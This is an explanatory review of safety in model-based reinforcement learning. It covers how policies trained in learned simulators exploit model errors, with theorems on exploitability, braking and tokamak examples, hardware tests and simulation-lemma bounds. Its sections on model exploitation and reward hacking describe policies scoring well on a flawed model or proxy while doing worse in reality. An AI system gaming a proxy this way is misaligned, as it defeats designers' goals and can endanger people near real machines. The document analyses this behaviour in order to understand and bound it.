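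Ordinary training can produce a similar result. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained a model of a simulated moon lander whose observations are only eight numbers. They saved the model every five epochs (passes through the training data) and measured how well a planner landed with each version. In one run, the smoothed average return peaked at 153 at epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while the prediction error on held-out data kept falling. Other runs with the same data and settings did not collapse. Smolyanskiy and Shock screened 108 statistics that an engineer could compute without running the real system, and none reliably predicted a collapse.

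It may be more common for extra accuracy to simply stop helping. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) continued to train an image-based model for a block-pushing task. The first extra epoch reduced one-step error by 32% and raised the planner's success rate from 90% to 94%. Four more epochs reduced the error by another 11%, but success stayed about the same. Across the fifteen models from these later stages, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. Success was also flat for starting positions that were rare in the data, where it began at 80%, so the task had not simply become too easy. However, each test could not detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points, so they might have missed a small benefit.

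Prediction error is therefore useful for rejecting bad models, but a poor guide for choosing between fairly good ones. All three experiments used planners, which have the advantage of replanning, rather than policies trained in the model. One way to make prediction error a better guide is to give more weight to the transitions that matter for the task. When Lambert and colleagues weighted transitions by their closeness to the best trajectory, control improved with small datasets, but the method requires knowing that trajectory in advance. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey later attempts in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and still describe how best to learn the model as unresolved.

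### When the model and reality disagree about which policy is better

Could a model be inaccurate and still safe to optimize against? It would be enough for the model to rank policies correctly, even if their scores were wrong. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, use this idea to define model exploitation. A model is *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

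$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi).$$

In other words, π is better in reality and π′ is better in the model.

Under their main theorem, the model is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an *open subset*, with two exceptions. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy along with every policy sufficiently close to it, so the probability of each action in each state can vary slightly and independently. The first exception is when every policy in the set has the same return, either in reality or in the model, so there is nothing to rank. The second is when the model ranks every pair of policies in the same order as their real returns.

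The problem remains even if we look only at good policies, because the policies whose real return is within a given margin of the best also contain an open subset, however small the margin. The policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state also contain one.

The reason is geometric. At any policy, the gradient g of the real return is the direction of change that raises it fastest, and the model's return has its own gradient ĝ. Suppose the policy has two adjustable numbers, with g = (1, 0) and ĝ = (0.8, 0.6), which are 37 degrees apart. A small step in the direction (−0.2, 0.6) changes the model's return at a rate of

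$$0.8\times(-0.2)+0.6\times 0.6=+0.2$$

and the real return at a rate of −0.2. The policies before and after the step are therefore a pair that the model and reality rank in opposite orders. Such a direction exists whenever the two gradients are nonzero and do not point in exactly the same direction.

The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way throughout the open subset. With finitely many states and actions, the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so its values in a small region determine its values everywhere. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use this to prove that if the gradients did align like this, all policies would rank in the same order in the model as in reality, which is one of the cases the theorem excludes.

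### The link to reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is a similar failure with a different cause. The dynamics may be correct, but the reward is an imperfect stand-in (a *proxy*) for what the designer wants, and the policy scores well on it while doing badly on the true goal. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They called a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the true return, and proved that this is a very strong condition when all stochastic policies are allowed.

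Bhamidipaty and colleagues borrowed the form of this definition, but they could not reuse the whole proof because return is linear in the reward (doubling every reward doubles the return) but not in the transition probabilities, which multiply together over a run. The gradient argument works for both problems and gives the earlier result on reward hacking as a special case.

Any case of model exploitation can also be turned into a case of reward hacking. When the model wrongly ranks a policy π′ above a policy π, a new reward can be built from how often each policy reaches each combination of state and action under the real dynamics, with later visits counting for less. The reward for a combination is the count for π′ minus the count for π. This reward ranks π′ above π, while the true reward ranks π above π′.

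An error in the reward cannot always be represented as an error in the dynamics model. Suppose the true reward is 1 for pressing button A, and the proxy reward is 1 for pressing button B. The two rewards give opposite rankings of a policy that always presses A and one that always presses B. No error in a dynamics model could reverse the ranking under the true reward, because neither that reward nor the policies depend on the state.

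Even the direction that works has limited practical use. Constructing the new reward requires already knowing which two policies the model ranks wrongly, so the construction does not turn a method for preventing reward hacking into one for preventing model exploitation.

The two problems also differ when there are only a few policies to compare. For almost any finite set of policies, some proxy reward ranks them differently from the true reward without reversing any pair, for example by scoring two policies as equal. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the same is not guaranteed for dynamics models. Their counterexample has three policies, which earn the full reward in every state, in one of two states, and in neither. Every possible dynamics model ranks these policies correctly, so exploitation cannot occur. The result therefore does not show that a model will misrank a short list of finished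 policies.

### What the theorem leaves open about a trained policy

The theorem covers only finite numbers of states and actions, but a robot's joint angles vary continuously. Dividing each of ANYmal D's 45 numbers into ten ranges would give 10⁴⁵ states, and no practical policy network has enough weights to vary its actions independently in every one. Its possible policies would therefore not contain an open subset. The gradient argument still applies to the network's weights. Unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, some small change to the weights raises the return in the model and lowers the real return.

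But training does not necessarily make that change, because it roughly follows ĝ. In the example above, a step along ĝ raises the model's return at a rate of 1 and the real return at a rate of 0.8. An exploitable model can therefore still produce a good policy, and the RWM policies that walked on real robots are evidence of this. A step along ĝ lowers the real return only when ĝ and g are more than 90 degrees apart. This is more likely near the policy with the highest real return, where g is small and the model's error makes up most of ĝ.

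The definition also treats a reversal between two nearly equal policies the same as a dangerous one. In a small example from Bhamidipaty and colleagues, with three states and a maximum possible return of 10, one model's transition probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.81, and its largest reversal is 0.66. Another model is more accurate, with probabilities that differ by up to 0.64, yet its largest reversal is 4.35. To separate small reversals from large ones, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also derive a planning horizon within which reversals above a chosen size cannot occur.

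In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider the definition by Skalse and colleagues too restrictive and propose a test that applies more directly to a trained policy. Given a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, they count optimizing the proxy as hacking if the resulting policy does worse than the base policy on the true reward. For a learned simulator, a natural base is the policy that collected the recordings. By this standard, the Doom agent trained at a temperature of 0.10 is a borderline case, with 193 points against 210 for random play. The agent trained at 1.00 clearly does not count as hacking, although its score in the model was about a third higher than in the actual game.

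The theorem applies to cost returns as well as rewards, so a model can rank the more dangerous of two policies as the safer one. But safety depends on whether a policy's real cost return is within the cost limit, and correct ranking does not guarantee that. If the limit is 1 and two policies have real cost returns of 0.3 and 0.4, both are within it even if the model ranks them in the wrong order. Now suppose the real cost return of every policy is three times its value in the model. The model ranks all policies correctly and is not exploitable under the definition, yet a policy with a cost return of 0.8 in the model has a real one of 2.4, which is over the limit.

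Models can overestimate the performance of many different policies. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared robot policies in learned video models and in a physics simulator, and two of the video models consistently overestimated success rates, especially for the weaker policies. According to the paper, a model trained mainly on successful demonstrations can still predict success too often when a policy departs from them.

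## How does a wrong prediction become an unsafe action on a real machine?

Once a policy runs on a real machine, errors in the learned simulator can cause harm only through what the policy learned from them. A vehicle approaching a wall is a good example because its stopping distance is easy to calculate by hand.

### A vehicle that brakes too late

The vehicle is moving at 10 m/s, and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second. Stopping from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* takes a distance of v²/2a, which here is 10 metres. The dynamics model has learned a deceleration of 6 m/s² instead of 5, so the simulated vehicle stops in 8.33 metres. Because the reward favours arriving quickly, training produces a policy that brakes as late as the model allows, with a safety margin of 1 metre. The policy therefore starts to brake 9.33 metres from the wall, and the real vehicle hits it at

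$$\sqrt{10^2-2\times 5\times 9.33}\approx 2.6\ \text{m/s}.$$

Training gives no warning of the collision. Every simulated run ends with the vehicle standing a metre from the wall, so the simulated cost return is zero. The one-step error also looks harmless. At fifty steps a second, the predicted speed is off by 0.02 m/s after one step, or 0.2% of the vehicle's speed. But when the real vehicle hits the wall 74 steps later, the model still places it 1.1 metres away.

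Careful testing at low speed would not produce a crash either, because the effect of the error grows with the square of the speed while the margin stays at 1 metre:

| Speed (m/s) | Policy starts braking at (m) | Real stopping distance (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.08 | 2.50 | Stops 58 cm from the wall |
| 7.5 | 5.69 | 5.63 | Stops 6 cm from the wall |
| 10 | 9.33 | 10.0 | Hits the wall at 2.6 m/s |
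| 20 | 34.3 | 40.0 | Hits the wall at 7.5 m/s |

The policy measures the distance to the wall as it brakes, but it can't use that feedback to correct the mistake, because it braked as late as possible and the brakes are already fully on. A policy that started braking 13.5 metres away, using two thirds of the available force, could brake harder if it got closer to the wall than expected. The real vehicle would need a deceleration of only 3.7 m/s² to stop in that distance.

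An error of the same size in the other direction would be harmless. If the model had learned 4 m/s², the policy would brake at full force from 13.5 metres away and stop 3.5 metres short of the wall. But training pushes the policy towards situations where the model overestimates the brakes. If the model overestimates them on one road surface and underestimates them on another, a policy rewarded for speed will choose the first surface whenever it can.

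### Tracing the error back

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 163 works on the safety of such systems and divides the route from data to action into six stages: data and observations; state and memory; dynamics and imagination (the model's rollouts); evaluation and planning; action and control; and feedback and update.

The vehicle's error could start in any of the first three stages. The recordings may contain only gentle braking, the state may leave out whether the road is wet, or the network may fit the recorded stops badly. In the fourth stage, the error leads training to favour late braking, and in the fifth, the vehicle brakes with no safety margin. An engineer could catch the mistake in the sixth stage. At 7.5 m/s the vehicle stopped 6 centimetres from the wall, although the model had predicted a metre, and comparing the two distances would have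 revealed the problem before anyone drove faster.

Dividing the process into stages is useful mainly because a measure at one stage can make up for an error at another. For example, braking earlier protects the vehicle whatever caused the model's mistake. An attacker can also cause such errors by tampering with the recordings or sensor readings.

### Recordings without failures

Operators avoid crashes, so logs of normal operation contain few or no failures. Suppose the vehicle's drivers never pressed the brake pedal more than halfway, which slowed the vehicle at 3 m/s². A network that continues this trend predicts 6 m/s² for a fully pressed pedal, but the real tyres start to slip and deliver only 5 m/s². The model could predict every recorded stop exactly and still cause the crash.

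The hour of real walking data used to train RWM-U has the same gap. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025), an earlier version of the RWM-U paper, reports that an expert policy produced all of the data, without a fall or a collision. Whenever the robot tilted in these recordings, the expert corrected the tilt and the robot recovered. A network trained on them may learn that a tilted robot tends to come upright, because it has few examples of a tilt followed by a different action. If a new policy fails to correct the tilt, the robot might then recover in the model but fall in reality.

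Li and colleagues also see an advantage in such data, because the model has to cover only a narrow range of well-behaved motion and a penalty for uncertainty discourages the policy from leaving that range. But they found this was not enough for fully stable training, and suggest adding simulated data.

In *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a learned simulator of HL-3, a Chinese tokamak (a ring-shaped fusion machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields). They used data from 832 successful discharges, or shots, which are runs of a few seconds. When they trained the model only on plasma currents of 300 to 600 kiloamperes (kA) and tested it on a 700 kA shot, its prediction of the current was off by 152.6 kA. That is about 22%, close to the 20% error in the braking example. Its predictions of the plasma's shape and position were still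 acceptable.

Adding two or four shots at 700 kA reduced the error in the current by 90%. For a walking robot, the equivalent might be a handful of recorded falls, but recording them requires letting the robot fall.

Adding failures to the training data can also give a misleading impression of progress. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) studies robot world models that predict success for actions that fail in reality. One retrained model gave lower scores to the failed actions in its training data, but also to actions that succeeded. Part of the apparent improvement was therefore a general drop in scores, which does not help a policy tell a safe action from a dangerous one.

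### Simulated runs that should have ended

A simulated run should end when the robot falls or hits something. If the model does not predict the fall, the simulated robot keeps earning reward. Suppose a policy earns 1 point per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, and would fall after 20 steps in reality. Its real return is about 18. If the model misses the fall, the policy's return over a 100-step rollout is about 63, the same as that of a policy that walks properly, so training does not favor the policy that stays up.

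Some models are designed not to predict collisions or other events that end a run. In *Learning to Walk With Less*, Affonso, Tommaselli and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict only a four-legged robot's motion and reward. They warn that its rollouts may contain physically invalid transitions in tasks where runs often end early, so they kept the learned part short. A physics simulator produced the first 12 steps of each run, the network added at most 4 more, and the next run started from the last state the physics simulator had produced.

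Even four steps predicted by the learned model lowered the reward when Affonso and colleagues used them from the start of training, before the model was accurate. The Unitree Go1 policy reached a reward of only 9, compared with 33 when they introduced the predicted steps gradually. All these results come from simulation on flat ground. A policy trained on hundred-step rollouts also has no physics simulator to correct the predictions after step 12.

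RWM's rollouts end when the model predicts a failure, which Li and colleagues define as the robot's body touching the ground. This works only if the training data includes labeled contacts. The hour of real walking data had no falls and no contact labels, and Li and colleagues blame the missing labels for noisy rewards and unstable training. They recommend adding simulated data, which includes the labels. Failure prediction, the part of the model that matters most for safety, may therefore depend on the physics simulator that the method was meant to replace.

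### Machines that change after training

A model can be correct when engineers train it and wrong by the time the policy runs. For example, the vehicle's brakes might have decelerated it at 6 m/s² when new but only 5 m/s² now that they are worn. The model would still fit all its recordings perfectly, and a test on held-out recordings from the same months would not reveal the problem, because the brakes were new in those too.

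Wu and colleagues report that engineering conditions on HL-3 shift continuously between discharges, and that shots with the same target differ noticeably even under the conventional controller. They trained the model on older shots and tested it on more recent ones, which is a better check than a random split because it includes some of the change. The test still covers only changes up to the last recorded shot.

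The measurements a policy receives can differ between training and deployment, as can the machine itself. Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, trained a simulator of DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, on smooth reconstructions of the plasma that become available only after a shot. During a shot, the policy has to rely on a faster and noisier estimate. The model did not learn well when trained on the fast estimates, so they instead added random noise to the policy's inputs during training, increasing it until performance in their simulated tests began to suffer. Random noise prepares a policy for scatter in the readings more than for a constant offset, such as a distance sensor that always reads half a metre too far.

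### The policy keeps the error after the model is gone

Wang and colleagues point out that a policy can retain biases from its simulated experience even if it never uses the model again. The policy in the vehicle is a network that turns speed and distance into a pedal position, so an engineer who inspects its weights will not find the figure of 6 for braking deceleration to compare with the real one.

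This makes the error harder to fix than it would be in a system that plans with the model while driving. Correcting the model from 6 to 5 would change a planner's next decision, but a trained policy would keep braking at 9.33 metres until someone retrained it. The vehicle's operators may not know which version of the model the policy came from. A safety filter that checks actions with the same faulty model would also approve the late braking.

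### Learned simulators on fusion machines

Several published hardware tests come from tokamaks, where physics simulation is slow and experiments are expensive. A bad command can end a shot early, and a sudden loss of the plasma can stress the machine. The policies must also act quickly; the one on HL-3 sets the voltages of 17 magnetic coils a thousand times a second.

Wu and colleagues trained that policy in their learned simulator in 22 minutes and ran it without further training. In one shot, it controlled the plasma for 400 milliseconds, with 30-millisecond transitions from and back to the conventional controller. The handover briefly disturbed the plasma current, and the policy corrected it. In another shot, the policy ran for 100 milliseconds with two targets for the plasma's shape set 0.2 below their training values. The plasma reached 0.131 and 0.423, against targets of 0.128 and 0.396.

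On HL-3, the software limited changes in each coil's voltage to 20 volts per millisecond, regardless of the policy's output, and the conventional controller handled the rest of the shot. Neither safeguard depends on the learned model being right. These two shots come from a longer series of experiments, so they show that the policy can work but not how often it does.

The DIII-D policy controlled a harder quantity, how fast the plasma rotates at different distances from its centre. Sonker and colleagues fitted 25 networks to about 18,000 past shots and trained the policy on rollouts from one randomly chosen network at a time. They describe the results on the machine as promising. As a precaution, they based the experiment on an earlier shot with stable, well-understood conditions and trained only on targets that the machine had reached in the same session as the simulated shot.

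PPO was chosen as the training algorithm because it had the lowest tracking error of 13 methods compared in simulation. The test environment was the average of the same 25 networks that PPO had trained in, so the comparison could not expose a mistake shared by all 25 networks.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, has a similar weakness because the same network, trained on past DIII-D shots, both generates the training data and scores the finished policies. To support this design, the paper cites the hardware experiment by Sonker and colleagues.

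The rampdown, the phase that ends a tokamak shot, often pushes the plasma towards several stability limits. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025) used a learned model to plan safe rampdowns on TCV, a Swiss tokamak. It used reinforcement learning to design the whole sequence in advance, with many versions of the model to allow for uncertainty. The experiments showed statistically significant improvements in the current and energy left in the plasma at the end. One test raised the plasma current 20% above the baseline, and the shot still ended successfully.

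That is a slightly larger step than the one from 600 to 700 kA, on which the HL-3 model failed. The comparison is loose because the machines and tasks differ, and Sonker and colleagues report that the TCV model also used known physics. An engineer can't judge whether a model will still be accurate beyond its data from the size of the step alone.

### A learned controller that drifted

*From Forecasting to Feedback* (Shi, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a temporal model that tracked a recorded run over 1,314 steps and a controller that stayed within tolerance inside a learned simulator. In shot #10311, however, the plasma drifted after a learned controller took over from the conventional one at 1.6 seconds. Shi and colleagues use the drift to motivate a controlled study and do not analyse its cause, which could have been the model, the sensors or the handover.

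In the study, the researchers replaced the machine with a physics solver calibrated to EXL-50U, a Chinese tokamak. They collected four datasets of 5,000 simulated runs each, trained a model on each dataset and a policy in each model, and tested every policy in the solver under six conditions. A full test lasted 0.4 seconds.

| What varied in the training data | Prediction error | Tests completed | How far the failed tests got |
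|---|---|---|---|
| Neither physics nor current targets | 0.83 | 4 of 6 | 66% on average |
| Plasma physics | 0.71 | 5 of 6 | 94% |
| Current targets | 0.65 | 5 of 6 | 68% |
| Both | 0.38 | 5 of 6 | 43% |

The most accurate model produced the policy whose one failure came earliest. This may be chance, because each of the last three rows depends on a single failed test of a single policy, but nearly halving the prediction error, from 0.71 to 0.38, did not reduce the number of failures. Two of the models also received extra information about the plasma's physics, so the data alone do not explain the differences.

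Shi and colleagues trained a second set of policies with random disturbances added to their actions, a common way to make a policy more robust. These policies completed only 5 of 24 tests, against 19 of 24 for the policies trained without disturbances, and passed none of the tests that the others failed. The researchers tried only one noise setting, and a milder one might have helped. But adding noise is evidently not a safe default, even though it improved the Doom agent's results in the real game.

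EXL-50U has voltage and current limits, interlocks that can stop the machine, and a conventional controller to fall back on. An equivalent in the braking example would be a separate emergency brake with its own distance sensor. It would have to act at least 10 metres from the wall, before the policy starts to brake, so an effective safeguard would sometimes override a policy that appears to be working normally.

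### Walking robots

On real hardware, a policy trained in RWM scored 0.90 ± 0.04 for following speed commands, compared with 0.90 ± 0.03 for one trained in a physics simulator. These scores give little information about rare falls. Li and colleagues also report that ANYmal D and the Unitree G1 humanoid stayed stable after unexpected impacts and on varied terrain.

Li and colleagues screened the RWM policies in a physics simulator before running them on robots. Early in training, RWM predicted higher rewards than the policy earned in the physics simulator, because the policy was exploiting small optimistic errors in RWM's predictions. The gap closed as RWM learned from the policy's new attempts. Two other training methods, SHAC and Dreamer, did not produce a policy fit for the robots, and this became clear before anyone risked the hardware. Li and colleagues say they deploy only policies they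 have validated under changed conditions. An engineer who uses a learned simulator because no physics simulator exists cannot screen policies this way.

RWM-U comes closer to that situation, since it can learn from about an hour of real walking. The evidence that its policy works on hardware is a video, which is encouraging but comes with no count of trials or falls, so it does not give a failure rate. *Offline Robotic World Model* describes in its main text a policy trained entirely on real data, without a physics simulator, but its appendix describes the real data alone as insufficient for fully stable learning. In simulated tests, policies trained with too small an uncertainty penalty collided or could not walk.

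The precautions for RWM-U that Li and colleagues describe in detail concern data collection. Besides the marked rectangle, the robot had a fallback command that drove it back towards the centre, and an operator could move the permitted area with a joystick. These measures kept the expert policy out of unsafe situations while it recorded the data, so the data left those situations out.

### Hydraulic machines and power plants

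In simulators of construction machines, a network can be used for only the part that is hard to model, such as hydraulic cylinders, which respond slowly and unevenly to commands. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Virtual Fixtures for Teleoperation of Hydraulic Construction Machine* (2023), a small network learned this response from one hour of data per joint. The researchers moved one joint at a time to reduce the risk of hitting something.

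The researchers could collect data one joint at a time, as a precaution, because the joints of their machine hardly affected one another. On a machine where several cylinders compete for the same oil pressure, such data would contain no example of that competition. The model would then overestimate how fast the arm moves when several joints work together, which could mislead a policy trained in it. The paper says that such a machine needs data from joints moving at the same time.

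The network's input also had to cover a delay of 550 milliseconds between command and response. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels about 28 centimetres in that time. A model with too short a history would associate the motion with the wrong command.

*Task Space Control of Hydraulic Construction Machines using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a learned actuator model to train a policy, which was then tested on a full-scale machine, the Brokk 170. The policy converts a desired speed in each direction into hydraulic commands, and the paper presents it as an aid for remote operation. An operator who chooses the speed can also stop the machine, which limits the harm a wrong prediction can cause.

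A later project, *Precision at Speed* (2026), tests new algorithms in a learned model of an excavator. It cites earlier work in which methods validated in this model also worked on the real excavator. That result supports using the model to compare methods, but it does not show that a particular policy is safe on the machine, because a method can transfer well on average and still occasionally produce a bad policy.

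*DeepThermal* (2021) describes an older industrial system for improving combustion in power plants, a process too complex for an accurate physics simulation. The system trained a policy partly in a learned simulator, filtered out suspicious simulated data and penalized unfamiliar states. It could also adapt its models as the plant slowly changed. The finished policy only displayed recommendations, and human operators made every adjustment to the plant. Combustion changes slowly enough for a person to consider each recommendation, which would be impossible with a tokamak policy that acts every millisecond.

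### How much harm is on record?

None of these hardware papers reports an injury or a damaged machine. The closest case to a failure on real equipment is the drift in shot #10311, and its cause is uncertain. The public record therefore contains very little evidence of harm from policies trained in learned simulators.

The published tests are weak evidence of safety. Most were short and took place in research facilities, with experts present and other controllers ready to take over. Researchers are also more likely to publish a policy that worked than one that broke a robot. Even ten tests in a row without a failure would be consistent with a policy that fails one time in four.

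*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) cites one serious accident, in which a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, as an example of the consequences of model exploitation. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car ran her over, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

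The source that *RENEW* cites does not support calling this model exploitation, in which a policy learns to take advantage of a simulator's errors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the events from an external investigation that Cruise commissioned, and does not mention a learned simulator or a policy trained in one. Koopman uses "world model" to mean the car's picture of its surroundings at that moment. Parts of the investigation report are heavily redacted, so we cannot rule out that Cruise used learned simulation somewhere in development.

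The car's estimate of the present situation was wrong. It lost track of the pedestrian about two seconds before hitting her and tracked her only intermittently after that. Its collision detector then registered a side impact instead of a person under the wheels. A twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began an automatic manoeuvre meant to move it somewhere safer. It dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h, until it detected abnormal wheel movement and stopped. Without that detection, it might have gone on for 30 metres.

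The case is still relevant to machines that rely on a fallback, because the fallback caused some of the harm. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in traffic, but not when a person is under the car. Remote staff had a video connection within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving again. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them.

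## How much of a safety guarantee survives an inaccurate model?

A trained policy that keeps its cost return within the limit in the model can still exceed the limit on the real machine if the real cost return differs enough from the simulated one. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds this difference in terms of the model's error on a single step. At common discount factors, the bound is loose unless the model is extremely accurate, and engineers can rarely measure the single-step error needed to calculate it.

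### The simulation lemma

The lemma measures error by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the model predicts a 2% chance of a fall on the next step and the real chance is 3%, the distance is at least 0.01. Let δ be the largest distance between the model's next-state distribution and the real one, over all states and actions. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the model gets these costs right.

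For a fixed policy, write V(s) for the real cost return starting from state s, and V̂(s) for the one in the model. Each equals the cost now plus γ times the average return from the next state. The cost now is the same in both, so it cancels. Adding and subtracting one term, as in the bound on error growth, gives

$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\,\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V(s')]\big)}_{\text{at most }\delta/(1-\gamma)}+\gamma\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[V(s')-\hat V(s')\big]}_{\text{at most }D}.$$

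Here P is the real next-state distribution, P̂ is the model's, and D is the largest gap between V and V̂ at any state. The first term is small because V lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), and the two distributions disagree about where to put at most δ of the probability. The same argument works with the signs reversed, so D ≤ γδ/(1−γ) + γD, and therefore

$$D\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

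The bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, which is roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, because an error can occur at any of those steps and affect the costs of about as many later ones. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this kind of quadratic growth as the reason some methods use rollouts of fewer than ten steps.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 99. The worst possible cost return is 100, so the lemma does not rule out a policy that never incurs a cost in the model but incurs one on nearly every step in reality.

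### The tight version

For larger errors, the formula gives impossible values. With δ = 0.1, it allows a gap of 990 between two numbers that both lie between 0 and 100. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces this to the recursion in the proof, which adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1.

They instead track how much probability the two distributions still share. Imagine running the model and the real system side by side from the same state, with their random draws matched as closely as possible. Two distributions at a distance of δ have 1−δ of their probability in common, so on each step the two runs stay together with a probability of at least 1−δ. After *t* steps they are still identical with a probability of at least (1−δ)ᵗ. Identical runs have identical costs, and once the runs separate, their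 costs differ by at most 1 per step. The discounted sum of the differences is then at most

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big[1-(1-\delta)^t\big]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}=\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma(1-\delta)\big)}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this is about 50, which is half the earlier figure but still half of the whole scale.

No better bound is possible from δ and γ alone, because some systems reach this one exactly. Lobel and Parr prove this with a two-state example, which can be adapted to a walking robot. The robot never falls in the model, but in reality it has a 1% chance of falling on each step, and once down it stays down at a cost of 1 per step. Its cost return is 0 in the model and about 50 in reality.

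If the robot instead got up after a single step on the ground, its real cost return would be only about 1, though the model's error would still be 0.01. The lemma does not account for recovery, so it can overstate the danger many times over for machines that recover from their failures.

### The chance of any violation

An engineer may care less about a discounted average than about whether the robot will hit anything at all in the next minute. The side-by-side argument covers this too. The two runs are identical for all of the first T steps with a probability of at least (1−δ)ᵀ, and identical runs either both contain a violation or both avoid one. The real and simulated chances of a violation within T steps therefore differ by at most

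$$1-(1-\delta)^T.$$

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves a tight bound of this kind on the distance between whole runs of a fixed length. The result covers continuous states as well as finite ones, which matters for robots.

For γ = 0.99 and T = 100, the three bounds are:

| Model error, δ | Cost return, simulation lemma | Cost return, tight version | Chance of a violation in 100 steps |
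|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 50 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 990 | 91 | Over 99.9% |

At δ = 0.01, a policy with no violations in the model could have a 63% chance of committing one within two seconds of real walking. An hour of walking is 180,000 steps, so keeping the added risk below 1% for that long requires a δ of about 1 in 18 million. The six million transitions in RWM-U's standard dataset would probably not include an event that rare.

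With no time limit, the bound rises to 100% for any δ above zero. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) describes how two states can count as close even though an outcome is possible from one and impossible from the other. For example, a robot may be unable to fall in the model but have a 1-in-10,000 chance of falling at each step in reality. If it keeps running, the real robot will eventually fall.

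### The safe horizon

The same calculation also works backwards, from a tolerable error to how far ahead the model can be trusted. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues ask when a model can reverse the ranking of two policies by a large margin. Their theorem on exploitable models shows that small reversals are almost unavoidable. A reversal is larger than a tolerance η when one policy is better by more than η in reality and the other is better by more than η in the model.

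Such a reversal requires the two policies' errors to add up to more than 2η, so at least one policy's return must differ by more than η between the model and reality. The tight bound rules this out if it is no larger than η. Solving for the effective horizon at which the bound equals η gives

$$H(\eta,\delta)=\frac{(1+\eta)+\sqrt{(1-\eta)^2+4\eta/\delta}}{2}.$$

No reversal larger than η can occur as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is at most H. When η = 1, H is 1 + 1/√δ, which is 11 steps at δ = 0.01 and 101 steps at δ = 0.0001. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore increases H only about ninefold. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(η/δ).

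The safe horizon matters for cost limits as well as rankings, because within it any policy's real cost return is at most η above its simulated one. At 50 steps per second, 11 steps take 0.22 seconds and 101 steps take about two seconds.

An engineer could always satisfy the condition by lowering γ, but this would also weaken the cost limit. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, a collision one second ahead has less than 1% of the weight of a collision now. The guarantee would then apply to a cost return in which events after the first second have almost no weight.

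These bounds can be far from what happens in a particular system. The two three-state models described earlier had largest reversals of 0.66 and 4.35, but their bounds are 8.8 and 8.5. Because the bounds are nearly equal, they are little help in judging which model is more dangerous to use.

### Training measures the average error, not the worst

The lemma uses the largest error over all states and actions, but a training loss is an average over the recordings. Suppose a model is exactly right on 99% of recorded transitions and completely wrong on the other 1%, in which a foot slips. Its average error is 0.01, but its largest error, δ, is 1. If a policy learns a fast gait in which a foot slips on a third of the steps, the model's average error over the policy's steps is 0.33.

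The lemma does not strictly need the error at every state. Tangri and Calliess use a version that averages the distance over the states and actions that the policy visits *in the simulator*. With costs between 0 and 1, the difference in cost return is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\varepsilon_0+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

where ε_T is that average distance and ε₀ is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of starting states. If the starting states match, this is the original formula with the average ε_T in place of the worst case δ. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves the same kind of bound with a constant twice as large.

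Differences between real and simulated starting states also loosen the bound. If 1% of real runs start in a situation that the simulator never includes, such as on a steep slope, ε₀ is at least 0.01. With γ = 0.99, that adds at least 1 to the bound, even if every later prediction is perfect.

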